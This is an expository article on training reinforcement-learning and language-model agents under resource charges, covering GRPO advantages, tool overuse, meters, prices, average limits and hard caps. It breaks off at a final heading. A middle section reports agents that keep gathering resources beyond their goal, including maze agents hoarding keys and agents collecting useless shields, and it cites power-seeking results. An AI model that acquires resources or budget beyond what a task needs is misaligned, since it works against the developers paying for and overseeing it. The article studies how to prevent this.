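# Charging reinforcement-learning agents for what they use: costed actions, hard budgets and whether frugality generalises

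## What it means to charge a learning agent for what it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule scores the outcome, and training makes actions that lead to high scores, or rewards, more likely. Developers now train language models this way to reason at length, run code and search the web, all of which use resources. Charging an agent means accounting for this use in training, either by subtracting some reward for each unit the agent uses or by limiting how much it may use.

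### Agents, tokens and rewards

An agent is the system that acts. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a rollout is one complete attempt that the training software records and learns from.

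A language model can be treated as a reinforcement-learning agent because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) treats the question plus everything the model has written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches its length limit. An agent with tools can also make a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. A program outside the model runs the request and sends back the result.

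When a task has a checkable answer, the reward is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### How several attempts become encouragement and discouragement

A reward of 1 means little without a comparison, since one more success on a problem the model nearly always solves tells us little. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the attempt's advantage, which applies to every token in that attempt. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

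The original work sampled 64 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two succeed and two fail, with different numbers of tool calls. The table shows the advantages first when the reward depends only on success, then when 0.05 is subtracted from the reward for every call.

| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Reward, success only | Advantage | Reward, 0.05 per call | Advantage |
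|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.95 | +1.35 |
| B | right | 9 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.55 | +0.56 |
| C | wrong | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.15 | −0.81 |
| D | wrong | 6 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.10 |

The success-only reward reinforces A and B equally. B made nine calls where A made one, and training reinforces all nine, including any that contributed nothing. With a penalty for each call, training reinforces A much more than B, though it still reinforces B somewhat for being right.

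The change is larger when every attempt succeeds. With a success-only reward, all four attempts then score 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness of GRPO for tasks that are too easy or too hard. With the charge added, four correct attempts with 1, 3, 5 and 7 calls get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the last two less likely even though they are correct. A charge of 0.005 gives the same advantages as a charge of 0.05, because GRPO divides the differences in reward by their spread, and a smaller charge shrinks both by the same factor.

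"The same encouragement" is slightly inaccurate, because the original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each attempt. Each token of a short correct answer is therefore rewarded more than each token of a long one, and each token of a long wrong answer is penalised less than each token of a short one. Liu and colleagues think this may explain part of the growth in response length during such training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as minor, since right and wrong attempts roughly balance. Either way, the bias is an unintended result of the averaging, which does not count tool calls.

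### Why success alone makes resources free

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the agent's choice as a simple inequality. An agent can answer from what it already knows or call a tool first. The call is worth making when

gain in the chance of success > (charge per unit of cost ÷ reward for success) × extra cost.

With a success-only reward, the charge is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too. Any call that raises the chance of success, even by one in ten thousand, is then worth making, however many calls came before it. They call this overuse "rational" because it increases the agent's expected reward.

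They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only correct answers. Average tool-call turns on held-out problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. To judge whether the model needed that many, they estimated a ceiling from 1,024 attempts per problem, based on the most calls that a correct solution took, and the trained models exceeded that ceiling.

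Further training then took 0.05 off each correct answer for every call and used larger groups of attempts. Across three maths tests, the model averaged 1.7 calls, against 5.1 under the success-only reward, and average accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. On the much harder 2024 AIME competition problems, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. With only thirty problems in that set, the drop could be noise, but it is also what one would expect if the charge had suppressed some useful calls. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, cut its calls from 2.8 to 1.1 and became slightly more accurate. These results cover one tool and one subject, so they are weak evidence about agents that search or buy things.

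An agent can also overuse tools, whatever the charge, if it misjudges how much a call will help. Zeng and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 2.2 calls per question even on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without any tool.

### Meter, price and budget

Charging an agent requires a meter, which is a rule for counting how much of a resource an episode used. The rule might count tokens generated, all tool calls executed, or only some of those calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), for example, penalises only the calls that a second language model judges unnecessary. Two meters can give very different readings for the same episode.

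A price is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit the meter counts, so the reward for an episode is the reward for success minus the price times the meter's reading. In the table above, the price was 0.05. With success worth 1, a call increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, and twenty calls cancel the reward for a success.

A budget is the amount of a metered resource allowed for one episode. It fixes a quantity and leaves the exchange rate open. Below the limit, each further unit is still free unless there is a price as well. The success-only training that Zeng and colleagues ran had a budget of 16 tool-call turns, and calls tripled underneath it. (The mathematics of constrained decision problems, in which an agent maximises reward while expected costs stay under set limits, connects the two, since a suitable price can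 be a means of enforcing a limit.)

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's internal budget from its external budget. The internal budget covers the model's own computation, which the paper measures mainly in tokens, such as another thousand tokens of reasoning by a coding agent. The external budget covers the money, time and stock that the agent's actions commit, as when a supply-chain agent orders another pallet.

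Internal use is easy to track as a single running total, but external use tends to involve several quantities that affect each other. In a warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from company data, the agent manages inventory for 24 weeks under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but has to be repaid later.

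A single action can draw on both budgets. A paid web search, for example, takes tokens to write and also incurs a fee. A meter that counts only tokens misses the fee, so an agent that thinks less and buys more would look frugal. Wasted tokens only cost money, but a bad order may also leave someone with a warehouse full of unwanted goods.

### The bill, and the habit of gathering

The everyday reason to charge an agent for what it uses is that running it costs money. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that AI bills were rising even as the cost of a token fell. A software executive told Fortune about an agent that wasted $1,000 of tokens in one weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president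 as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees".

Some firms have set their own limits, such as Uber's cap of $1,500 a month on each employee's token spending (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Amazon had earlier ranked its staff by how many tokens they used, which encouraged them to use more. Much of this spending comes from the tasks people chose to give agents, and changing a reward function won't affect those choices. Training can change only what the agent decides for itself, such as whether to make another call.

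The other reason comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Money, computing time and access are useful for almost any task, so training on many tasks will often reinforce acquiring them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power over the environment. Trained agents are not optimal policies, and how much the theorem implies about them is open to dispute. An agent that gathers resources only because they help it achieve its goals should stop once more of them no longer helps. The worry is that training might produce an agent that keeps gathering them because doing so has become a goal in itself.

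Something like this has happened in small video-game worlds. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

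*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version in a grid world where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it and shields protect against monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

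In both cases the reward was correct, but the agent learned something else from it. A designer can also build the mistake into the reward, for instance by adding a small reward for useful intermediate steps to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example in which even a slight reward of this sort makes the best-scoring policy stay in the intermediate state forever and never reach the goal. The example depends on the agent being able to stay in the intermediate state indefinitely but unable to revisit the goal state often, so it shows that the damage can be severe, but not how common it is.

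An agent that books some spare computing time may be doing what a careful engineer would do, and one that never keeps any slack will fail whenever something goes wrong. It is hard to tell from a single episode whether an agent is being prudent or hoarding.

A price makes surplus resources a loss instead of a harmless extra, but the maze shows why this might not be a sufficient remedy. Suppose each key collected had subtracted a tenth of the reward for opening a chest. In training nearly every key still opened a chest, so an agent pursuing keys and an agent pursuing chests would have incurred similar charges and earned similar rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to this environment and notes that most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the two goals. For a price to separate them, some training episodes have to offer more of the resource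 than the task can use.

When training charges an agent for what it uses, the agent might learn a general disposition to use no more of anything than the task needs. It might instead learn only to keep the one measured quantity low, or something between the two.

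## Choosing what to count: tokens, tool calls, steps, time or money

Training can only reward an agent for savings that are measured, so designers have to choose what to count before they set a penalty or limit. The usual candidates are the tokens the model writes, the tokens it reads, tool calls, turns, processor time and money. These often rise and fall together, but when they don't, the choice determines which way of working training reinforces.

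### What each meter counts and misses

The simplest measure of a language model's usage is the number of tokens it generates. *FrogNano* (2026), which trained a small coding agent, counts the agent's reasoning, messages and tool-call text, but not what the tools return. The agent controls this number directly because it produces every token counted. However, the count omits everything the agent reads, which can account for most of the cost.

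At each turn the model re-reads the whole history, including the instructions, its own earlier text and every tool result. If each turn adds *d* tokens, then *n* turns re-read *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens added per turn, ten turns re-read 90,000 tokens and forty turns re-read 1.56 million. A file opened on the second turn therefore adds far more to this total than the same file opened near the end. Providers reduce the cost by caching (storing) the processed history and charging less for reading it again.

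Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they examined most closely, cached re-reading accounted for the largest share of both tokens and dollar cost in every phase of the work. They also had each model inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting. All the models' estimates were too low, and the best correlation with actual use was 0.39. Input was usually harder to predict than output, plausibly because the number of input tokens a file adds depends on how many turns remain after it is opened.

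Tool calls are much easier for an agent to keep track of, but one call can use fifty times as many tokens as another. Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, *Pricing*, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. Fetching either takes one call, which has no separate fee. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading the web page costs 2 cents and the paper $1, not counting any re-reading.

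A turn is one round trip, in which the model writes, the tools run and the results come back. An agent can put several calls into one turn, which often saves tokens. Forty calls that each add 2,000 tokens cause 1.56 million tokens of re-reading if made one at a time, but 360,000 if made in ten batches of four. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a coding model that learned to make calls in parallel when training charged for calls and turns as well as tokens. If training charged only for turns, the charge for forty speculative searches in one batch would be the same as for a single careful search.

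Processor time is closest to what a developer with its own machines runs short of. The agent can hardly predict it, because it depends on the hardware, other people's requests and the state of the server. Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, found that starting a model server from cold took 70 seconds, while waking one whose process had stayed alive took half a second. If waiting counted as time used, two identical rollouts could earn different rewards just because one had to wait for a cold start. Measuring only time would also leave out the 3.7 GiB of memory that the sleeping server held on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model.

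Money combines several of these quantities into one figure, which depends heavily on the price list used. One output token costs as much as 50 cached input tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but as much as 200 on Fable 5.2. Bai and colleagues found that re-reading dominated for an older model, but this may not hold for a newer one. Price lists also change, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1 did. A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that listed token prices put models in the wrong order of actual cost in about one in three of 336 comparisons, because models differ in how much they write and how many turns they take.

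An agent that knows the prices can work out what it has spent, but it can't forecast its future spending any better than it can forecast its input tokens. Counting money also leaves out anything that is currently free. For example, Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours of code execution a month, so running code adds nothing to the bill until the allowance runs out, after which each further hour costs 5 cents.

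### Two solutions to one task

Suppose two rollouts fix the same bug. Rollout A generates many reasoning tokens and opens few files, while rollout B generates few reasoning tokens and reads much of the code. The quantities and prices here are invented. Generated tokens cost $20 per million, and tokens read cost $0.50 or $0.20 per million, depending on the price list.

| Meter | Rollout A | Rollout B | Cheaper |
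|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 12,000 | 4,000 | B |
| Tokens generated and read | 72,000 | 604,000 | A |
| Tool calls | 4 | 20 | A |
| Money, reading at $0.50 per million | $0.27 | $0.38 | A |
| Money, reading at $0.20 per million | $0.25 | $0.20 | B |

Neither rollout changes between the last two rows. A discount on reading is enough to reverse the result.

If GRPO compares only these two successful rollouts, the size of the charge makes no difference, so whether training encourages thinking or looking around depends only on what the meter counts.

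### Fewer tokens, more processor time

Wei and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in a working system that answers a stream of requests, many of the same type. The system can call a language model (Qwen3.5-9B) for every request, or have the model write a small program that answers later requests of that type without a model call. A program is saved to a library only after passing eight test inputs, and each policy started with an empty library. Under sustained demand, 48 requests arrived in each 24-second window.

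One policy built a tool whenever the expected saving in tokens justified it. It used 74% fewer tokens but 86% more GPU time than a policy that never built tools.

The researchers then timed individual calls for two kinds of request. For the first, answering took 77 milliseconds of GPU activity and building the tool took 378, so the tool made up for its building time on its fifth use. For the second, the figures were 54 and 4,294 milliseconds, and the tool needed 80 uses. Counted in tokens, the same two tools needed only two and three uses. A tool of the second kind that is used twenty times therefore saves tokens but takes more GPU time than answering without it. The two measures probably differ because a model can process its input in parallel but has to write one token at a time, so writing a program takes more GPU time per token than reading a question and giving a short answer.

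The extra GPU time had some benefit. In another comparison under sustained demand, building tools raised the number of correct answers delivered on time from 53 to 171 out of 192. A policy that decided by GPU time instead of tokens cut GPU activity by 71% but delivered 32 fewer correct answers on time. The GPU figures exclude the CPU time needed to run the finished tools. These policies were scheduling rules, not trained by reinforcement learning, but an agent charged only for tokens would have the same incentive to build tools.

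### Whether a token always buys the same help

Under a shared token budget, a thousand tokens of planning count the same as a thousand tokens of documentation. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, tested this equivalence on 194 failed attempts at short programming exercises and 126 failed fixes in full code repositories. They froze each attempt at the point of failure and had a model revise it once under each of the eight combinations of three kinds of help: a planning call of up to 2,048 tokens, a packet of information about the task, and a report from running public tests. They scored each revision with held-out tests. They used six models on the exercises and four on the repositories.

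If tokens were interchangeable, the total number of tokens in a combination would predict the result about as well as its contents. With a written specification as the information, this held in one case out of ten, GPT-5.6 on the short exercises, where the two predictors tied. Neither predicted well, and the contents explained at most 16% of the variation. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the exercises, the share of held-out tests passed rose by 0.80 per 1,000 tokens of specification, compared with 0.17 for test reports and 0.04 for planning.

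The figure for specifications overstates their value, because they were written by another model that could see the correct solution, and the token count includes reading a specification but not obtaining the information in it. On the repositories, code retrieved by search, which a deployed agent could get, had almost no value. The experiment also allowed only one revision, so it does not measure how much test reports help an agent that can keep trying.

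This doesn't rule out charging by the token, because the charge has to track what resources cost, and the reward for success already reflects what they are worth. The result matters more to anyone who gives two agents equal token budgets and assumes they have had equal help. It also suggests agents may spend a budget badly. When Lyu and colleagues let four of the models choose one kind of help, three asked for test reports at least 95% of the time, and on the exercises these three gained less than they would have by choosing at random.

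### Gaps in the definition

A budget measured in tool calls needs a rule for calls that fail. The search method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts a successful tool call as 1 and any other action as 0. Its separate token budget covers only output. A failed call therefore uses up only the tokens needed to write it, and the five passages that each search returns don't count towards either budget. This does little harm here, because the method steers a model that is already trained. An agent trained under the same rule would have little reason to avoid malformed calls, and might learn to use more of whatever isn't counted.

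The rule does match some real bills. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and nothing for a search that ends in an error. But the failed search still takes time, and the model has to process the error message.

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) makes the opposite choice in training a coding agent. An invalid action or a tool error contributes −0.5 to the turn, and a response longer than 2,048 tokens can contribute another −0.5, but the combined penalty is capped at −0.25 per turn. One error is enough to reach the cap, so an overlong response in the same turn adds no further penalty. Penalising errors can also discourage the agent from running a program that might crash, which is often the quickest way to find out what is wrong with it.

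A charging scheme also needs a rule for failed or unused work. Wei and colleagues charge for failed builds and for tools that are never used. Two of their tool-building policies used 5,649 and 8,711 tokens on tools that never brought enough benefit to justify that use. Counting only successful builds would have left out some of those tokens.

### One price or several limits

A developer who cares about several resources can add them up with weights or limit each one separately. Cursor adds them up. Thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, calls and turns go into a weighted sum *x*, and the penalty is

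((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The price of the next small unit is the derivative, (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which falls as *x* grows. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, it starts at 1 and has dropped to 0.1 by the time *x* reaches 99. Cursor's reason is that extra effort is more noticeable on an easy task than on a long one. But because the curve applies to the sum, an agent that has already written a great deal pays less for its next tool call, even though the call costs the developer as much as before.

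The weights are exchange rates, and market prices supply only some of them. In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also price waiting. To each token's price they add the time the token takes multiplied by the wage of the person waiting. At a hypothetical wage of $36 an hour, a second of waiting costs one cent, as much as 500 output tokens at $20 per million.

Changing these rates can change which approach is most cost-effective, as well as the total cost. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) priced input and output tokens separately in a method where a group of reasoners shares context. As input became cheaper, the most cost-effective group size generally increased, although for one small model on one test, a group of one stayed best at every price ratio.

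A weighted sum also lets savings in one resource offset excess use of another. This is reasonable for resources a developer can buy at a steady price, but it works poorly for resources that can run out, such as GPU memory, because saving tokens doesn't increase a chip's memory capacity.

Setting a separate limit for each resource avoids having to choose an exchange rate between them. Li and colleagues' tightest setting gave a reasoning model five tool calls and 2,000 output tokens. Their method narrows the model's search according to whichever budget has the smaller fraction left, so an agent with four of its five calls but only a tenth of its tokens behaves as if a tenth of everything remained. However, the agent can't trade its spare calls for the few hundred extra tokens that might finish the task. A limit set too low can end an episode while the other budgets are almost unused.

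Either way, recording each resource separately is useful. Wei and colleagues do this for tokens, GPU time and memory, and combine them only through explicit prices. A developer can then recalculate the cost of old rollouts when prices change, but an agent trained on the old prices will keep the behaviour it learned under them.

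## A price, an average limit or a hard cap

After choosing a meter, the developer must decide how much use is acceptable. "Seven tool calls per task" could mean seven on average, no more than seven in most episodes, or never more than seven. Each of these rules trains different behaviour, as does a fixed price per call.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard way to write down a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and adds a cost for each action and a limit on the total. In the notation of Kushwaha and colleagues, the task is to find the policy π that

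maximises J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, c is the amount the meter adds for that step, and d is the limit. E is the average over everything random, including which task the agent gets and which actions it takes. If there are several resources, each has its own c and d.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. This is often convenient for rewards but misleading for a budget, because with γ = 0.9, sixteen calls in a row count as about 8.1. The rest of this section therefore sets γ to 1 for budgets, so that every call counts in full.

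The E in the constraint means the limit applies to the average episode. Many developers want something stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven versions of the constraint. For budgets, the main choices are the three limits below and a plain price. C is the total cost of an episode, R its reward and B the budget.

| Requirement | Formula |
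|---|---|
| Fixed price *p* | maximise E[R − *p*C], with no limit |
| Average limit | E[C] ≤ B |
| Probability limit | P(C > B) ≤ δ |
| Hard cap | P(C ≤ B) = 1 |

A policy that meets the hard cap also meets the average limit and the probability limit for the same B, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose each episode is one task. Half the tasks are easy and take 4 tool calls, and half are hard and take 16. A solved task earns 1, the agent can tell the two kinds apart before it starts, and skipping a task is free. The best policy under each rule gives these results:

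| Rule | Hard tasks attempted | All tasks solved | Average calls | Most calls in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.05 per call | 100% | 100% | 10 | 16 |
| Price of 0.07 per call | 0% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Average limit of 7 | 62.5% | 81.25% | 7 | 16 |
| Over 7 calls in at most 10% of episodes | 20% | 60% | 3.6 | 16 |
| Hard cap of 7 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 4 |

At a price of 0.05, the agent earns 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 from a hard task, so it attempts the task. At 0.07 it would earn 1 − 1.12 = −0.12, so it skips the task. The agent averages 10 calls below a price of 1/16 (0.0625) and 2 calls above it. No price reliably produces an average of 7, since even at exactly 1/16 the agent earns the same whatever share of the hard tasks it attempts.

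The switch is abrupt in training too, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If half the rollouts in a group solve a hard task and the other half skip it, the solving rollouts get an advantage of +1 at any price below 1/16 and −1 at any price above it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general weakness of fixed penalties, which set a trade-off but don't specify the resulting level of use. In one of their examples, a neural network has to do without at least half of its parameters, and finding a penalty that met this target without overshooting it by much took seven full training runs. They also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement as much as raising a limit does but can pass for routine tuning.

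Those experiments are not in reinforcement learning, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem there in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much of the rest as possible in the third. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that it learns to do this.

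The easy-and-hard example exaggerates the jump because it has only two kinds of task. With many levels of difficulty, raising the price slowly would make the agent drop a few tasks at a time, and some price would probably give a figure close to 7. The developer would still have to find that price by trial and error, and find it again whenever the mix of tasks changed.

An average limit of 7 calls per task sets the agent's usage directly. Easy tasks give more successes per call, so the agent does all of them, which uses 0.5 × 4 = 2 calls per task on average and leaves 5. Attempting every hard task would take 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the agent can attempt 5/8 of them, or 62.5%. It solves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81.25% of all tasks.

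To do this, the agent has to treat identical hard tasks differently, for instance by choosing at random. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that an agent with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomise in more than K states. Here there is one limit, so the agent needs to randomise only when a hard task arrives.

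Episodes vary widely around the average, and 31% use 16 calls, more than twice the limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in controllers trained to balance a simulated double pendulum while limiting a safety cost. Two standard methods met the limit on average, but only because low costs from some starting positions offset high costs from others. Some episodes looked like those of a controller trained without a limit.

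A probability limit controls how often episodes exceed a set number of calls. Every attempt at a hard task takes more than 7 calls, so if at most 10% of episodes may exceed 7, the agent can attempt a fifth of the hard tasks. But the rule doesn't limit the size of an overrun, so an episode that has passed 7 calls can make a thousand more without affecting compliance.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent. In the example, an average limit of 7 calls guarantees only that at most 7/16 of episodes, about 44%, use 16 calls or more. Lowering that bound to 10% requires an average limit of 1.6 calls, which isn't enough even for the easy tasks, so the agent would solve 40% of all tasks instead of 60%.

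No hard task fits under the hard cap of 7, so the agent behaves exactly as it does at a price of 0.07. But if a solved hard task were worth 2, an agent charged 0.07 per call would attempt all of them, for a net gain of 0.88 each, while the capped agent would still attempt none.

### What one more call is worth

The shadow price of a limit is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would make possible. Under an average limit of B calls, for B between 2 and 10, the share of tasks solved is

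V(B) = 1/2 + (B − 2)/16.

Its slope is 1/16. For example, raising the limit from 7 to 8 lets the agent attempt another eighth of the hard tasks, or a sixteenth of all tasks, so the share solved rises from 81.25% to 87.5%. For limits below 2, the slope is 1/4 because the extra call goes to easy tasks. Above 10, the slope is zero because the agent already solves everything.

A price of 1/16 is also the point at which attempting a hard task and skipping it are equally good for the agent. The two values match because the limit in a CMDP can be replaced by a price on each unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, which equals the shadow price at the best policy. Training can search for this price automatically by raising it when average use is over the limit and lowering it when average use is under.

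The shadow price is useful for checking whether a limit makes sense. If a solved task is worth $2 to the developer, one more call is worth 12.5 cents. If calls actually cost 3 cents, the limit of 7 is too tight, and if they cost 20 cents it is too loose. (A positive shadow price also means that the agent would earn more reward if it could get its budget raised.)

Under a hard cap, the value of one more call can change abruptly. In the example, the agent solves half the tasks under any cap from 4 to 15 and all of them at 16, so raising the cap by one call gains nothing at 7 but doubles the number of tasks solved at 15. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that such jumps are possible in general, so a tiny change in a budget or a cost can sharply reduce what the best policy achieves. A developer who sets a hard cap should try several values, since the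 result at one cap may be a poor guide to the result at the next.

### Why a hard cap needs the remaining budget

So far the agent could decide before its first call whether a task would fit. Now suppose an episode consists of two tasks in sequence, with a hard cap of 20 calls across both. An easy first task leaves 16 calls, which is enough for a hard one, while a hard first task leaves only 4. The agent should therefore attempt a hard second task if 16 calls remain and skip it if only 4 do.

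An agent that knows its remaining budget solves both tasks unless both are hard, in which case it solves one, so it solves 87.5% of all tasks. An agent that sees only the current task has to skip every hard task to stay within the cap in every episode, which leaves it with 50%. If it attempted hard tasks even rarely, it would sometimes attempt both tasks in an episode where both are hard and use 32 calls.

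Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove the point with an even smaller example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. In a single state, an agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a damage budget of Δ, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that sees only the state must give "left" the same probability every time, and any probability above zero risks exceeding the budget, so to stay within it the policy must always go right, which earns the least reward.

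The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. It starts at B and falls by the cost of each action. Sootla and colleagues also replace the normal objective with a large penalty once the remaining budget drops below zero. With both changes, ordinary training algorithms can be used unmodified. When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum controller performed much worse and left much of its budget unused, apparently because it was acting cautiously. The same removal did little harm on a simpler pendulum, where every episode started from nearly the same position. Costs at any given point were similar across episodes, so the controller didn't need a running total.

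*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that, in theory, an infinite penalty on overspending gives the same best policies as a cap on every episode. A finite penalty leaves some gambles worthwhile. If an action raises the chance of success by 0.1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the budget, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter it. In practice, very large penalties can make overspending more common. Sootla and colleagues got fewer overspending episodes as they raised the penalty from 0 to 100, but some more at 10,000 and above, which they attributed to numerical problems.

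A language-model agent has part of the information it needs because its state includes the text of its earlier calls, but it also has to know the cap and keep an accurate count.

Once the budget is an input, the developer can change it without retraining. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) use budgeted Markov decision processes, in which a single policy learns to act well across a range of budgets. They tested this on simulated spoken dialogue and driving. When the budget falls between two options, the policy chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that average use meets the budget. In the easy-and-hard example, doing only easy tasks averages 2 calls and doing everything averages 10, so a budget of 7 means doing everything with probability (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 5/8, the same fraction as before.

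A budgeted process of this kind still limits only expected cost. The budget in its state is an allowance for average future spending, not the balance left in a particular episode. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) explain in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that subtracting actual costs from the budget is enough to enforce a limit on expected cost when outcomes are certain, but not when they are random. Suppose a search takes 1 call or 9 with equal chance. It satisfies an average limit of 5, but subtracting the actual cost leaves a balance of −4 half the time. Their method therefore tracks a different quantity in random settings and rules out actions whose expected future cost is too high. Under a hard cap, the agent would need at least 9 calls left before starting the search.

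### How difficult the planning is

A limit on expected cost is comparatively easy to plan for. If the problem is small and fully known and the agent may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy efficiently.

Hard caps are more difficult because they contain the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. To express it as a capped task, each step offers the agent an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the weight limit is the cap. McMahan and Zhu use this to show that finding the best policy under a hard cap is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. With two or more capped resources, even finding a policy that respects all the caps is NP-hard. This second result matters only when some spending is unavoidable, since an agent that can always stop for free can comply by doing nothing.

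The difficulty comes from the number of running totals an agent might reach. That number is small for tool calls, because a cap of 100 calls allows only 101 possible totals. It becomes a problem when costs are finely divided, such as prices in fractions of a cent. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem with only 15 steps and random costs. An approximate version, which rounds the running total, handled 100 steps in 2 seconds but may exceed the budget by up to 10%. A developer who can't accept the overrun can plan with a slightly smaller budget, though the resulting policy may fall well short of the best one.

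Efficient approximation methods for probability limits came later. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method, which works if small overruns of both the budget and the permitted probability are acceptable. The method also handles combinations of different types of limit, such as an average limit on tokens and a hard cap on money.

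Both papers also cover limits that must hold at every moment of an episode. For calls and tokens, this is the same as a cap on the final total, because the total never falls. Refunds can lower the total for money, so an agent with a $100 budget could exceed it by paying a $150 deposit, then get the deposit back and end within budget.

These results are about exact planning in problems small enough to write out in full. Nobody plans exactly for a language-model agent, so the results provide little evidence about how hard it is to train one to respect a cap.

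### Which rule suits which job

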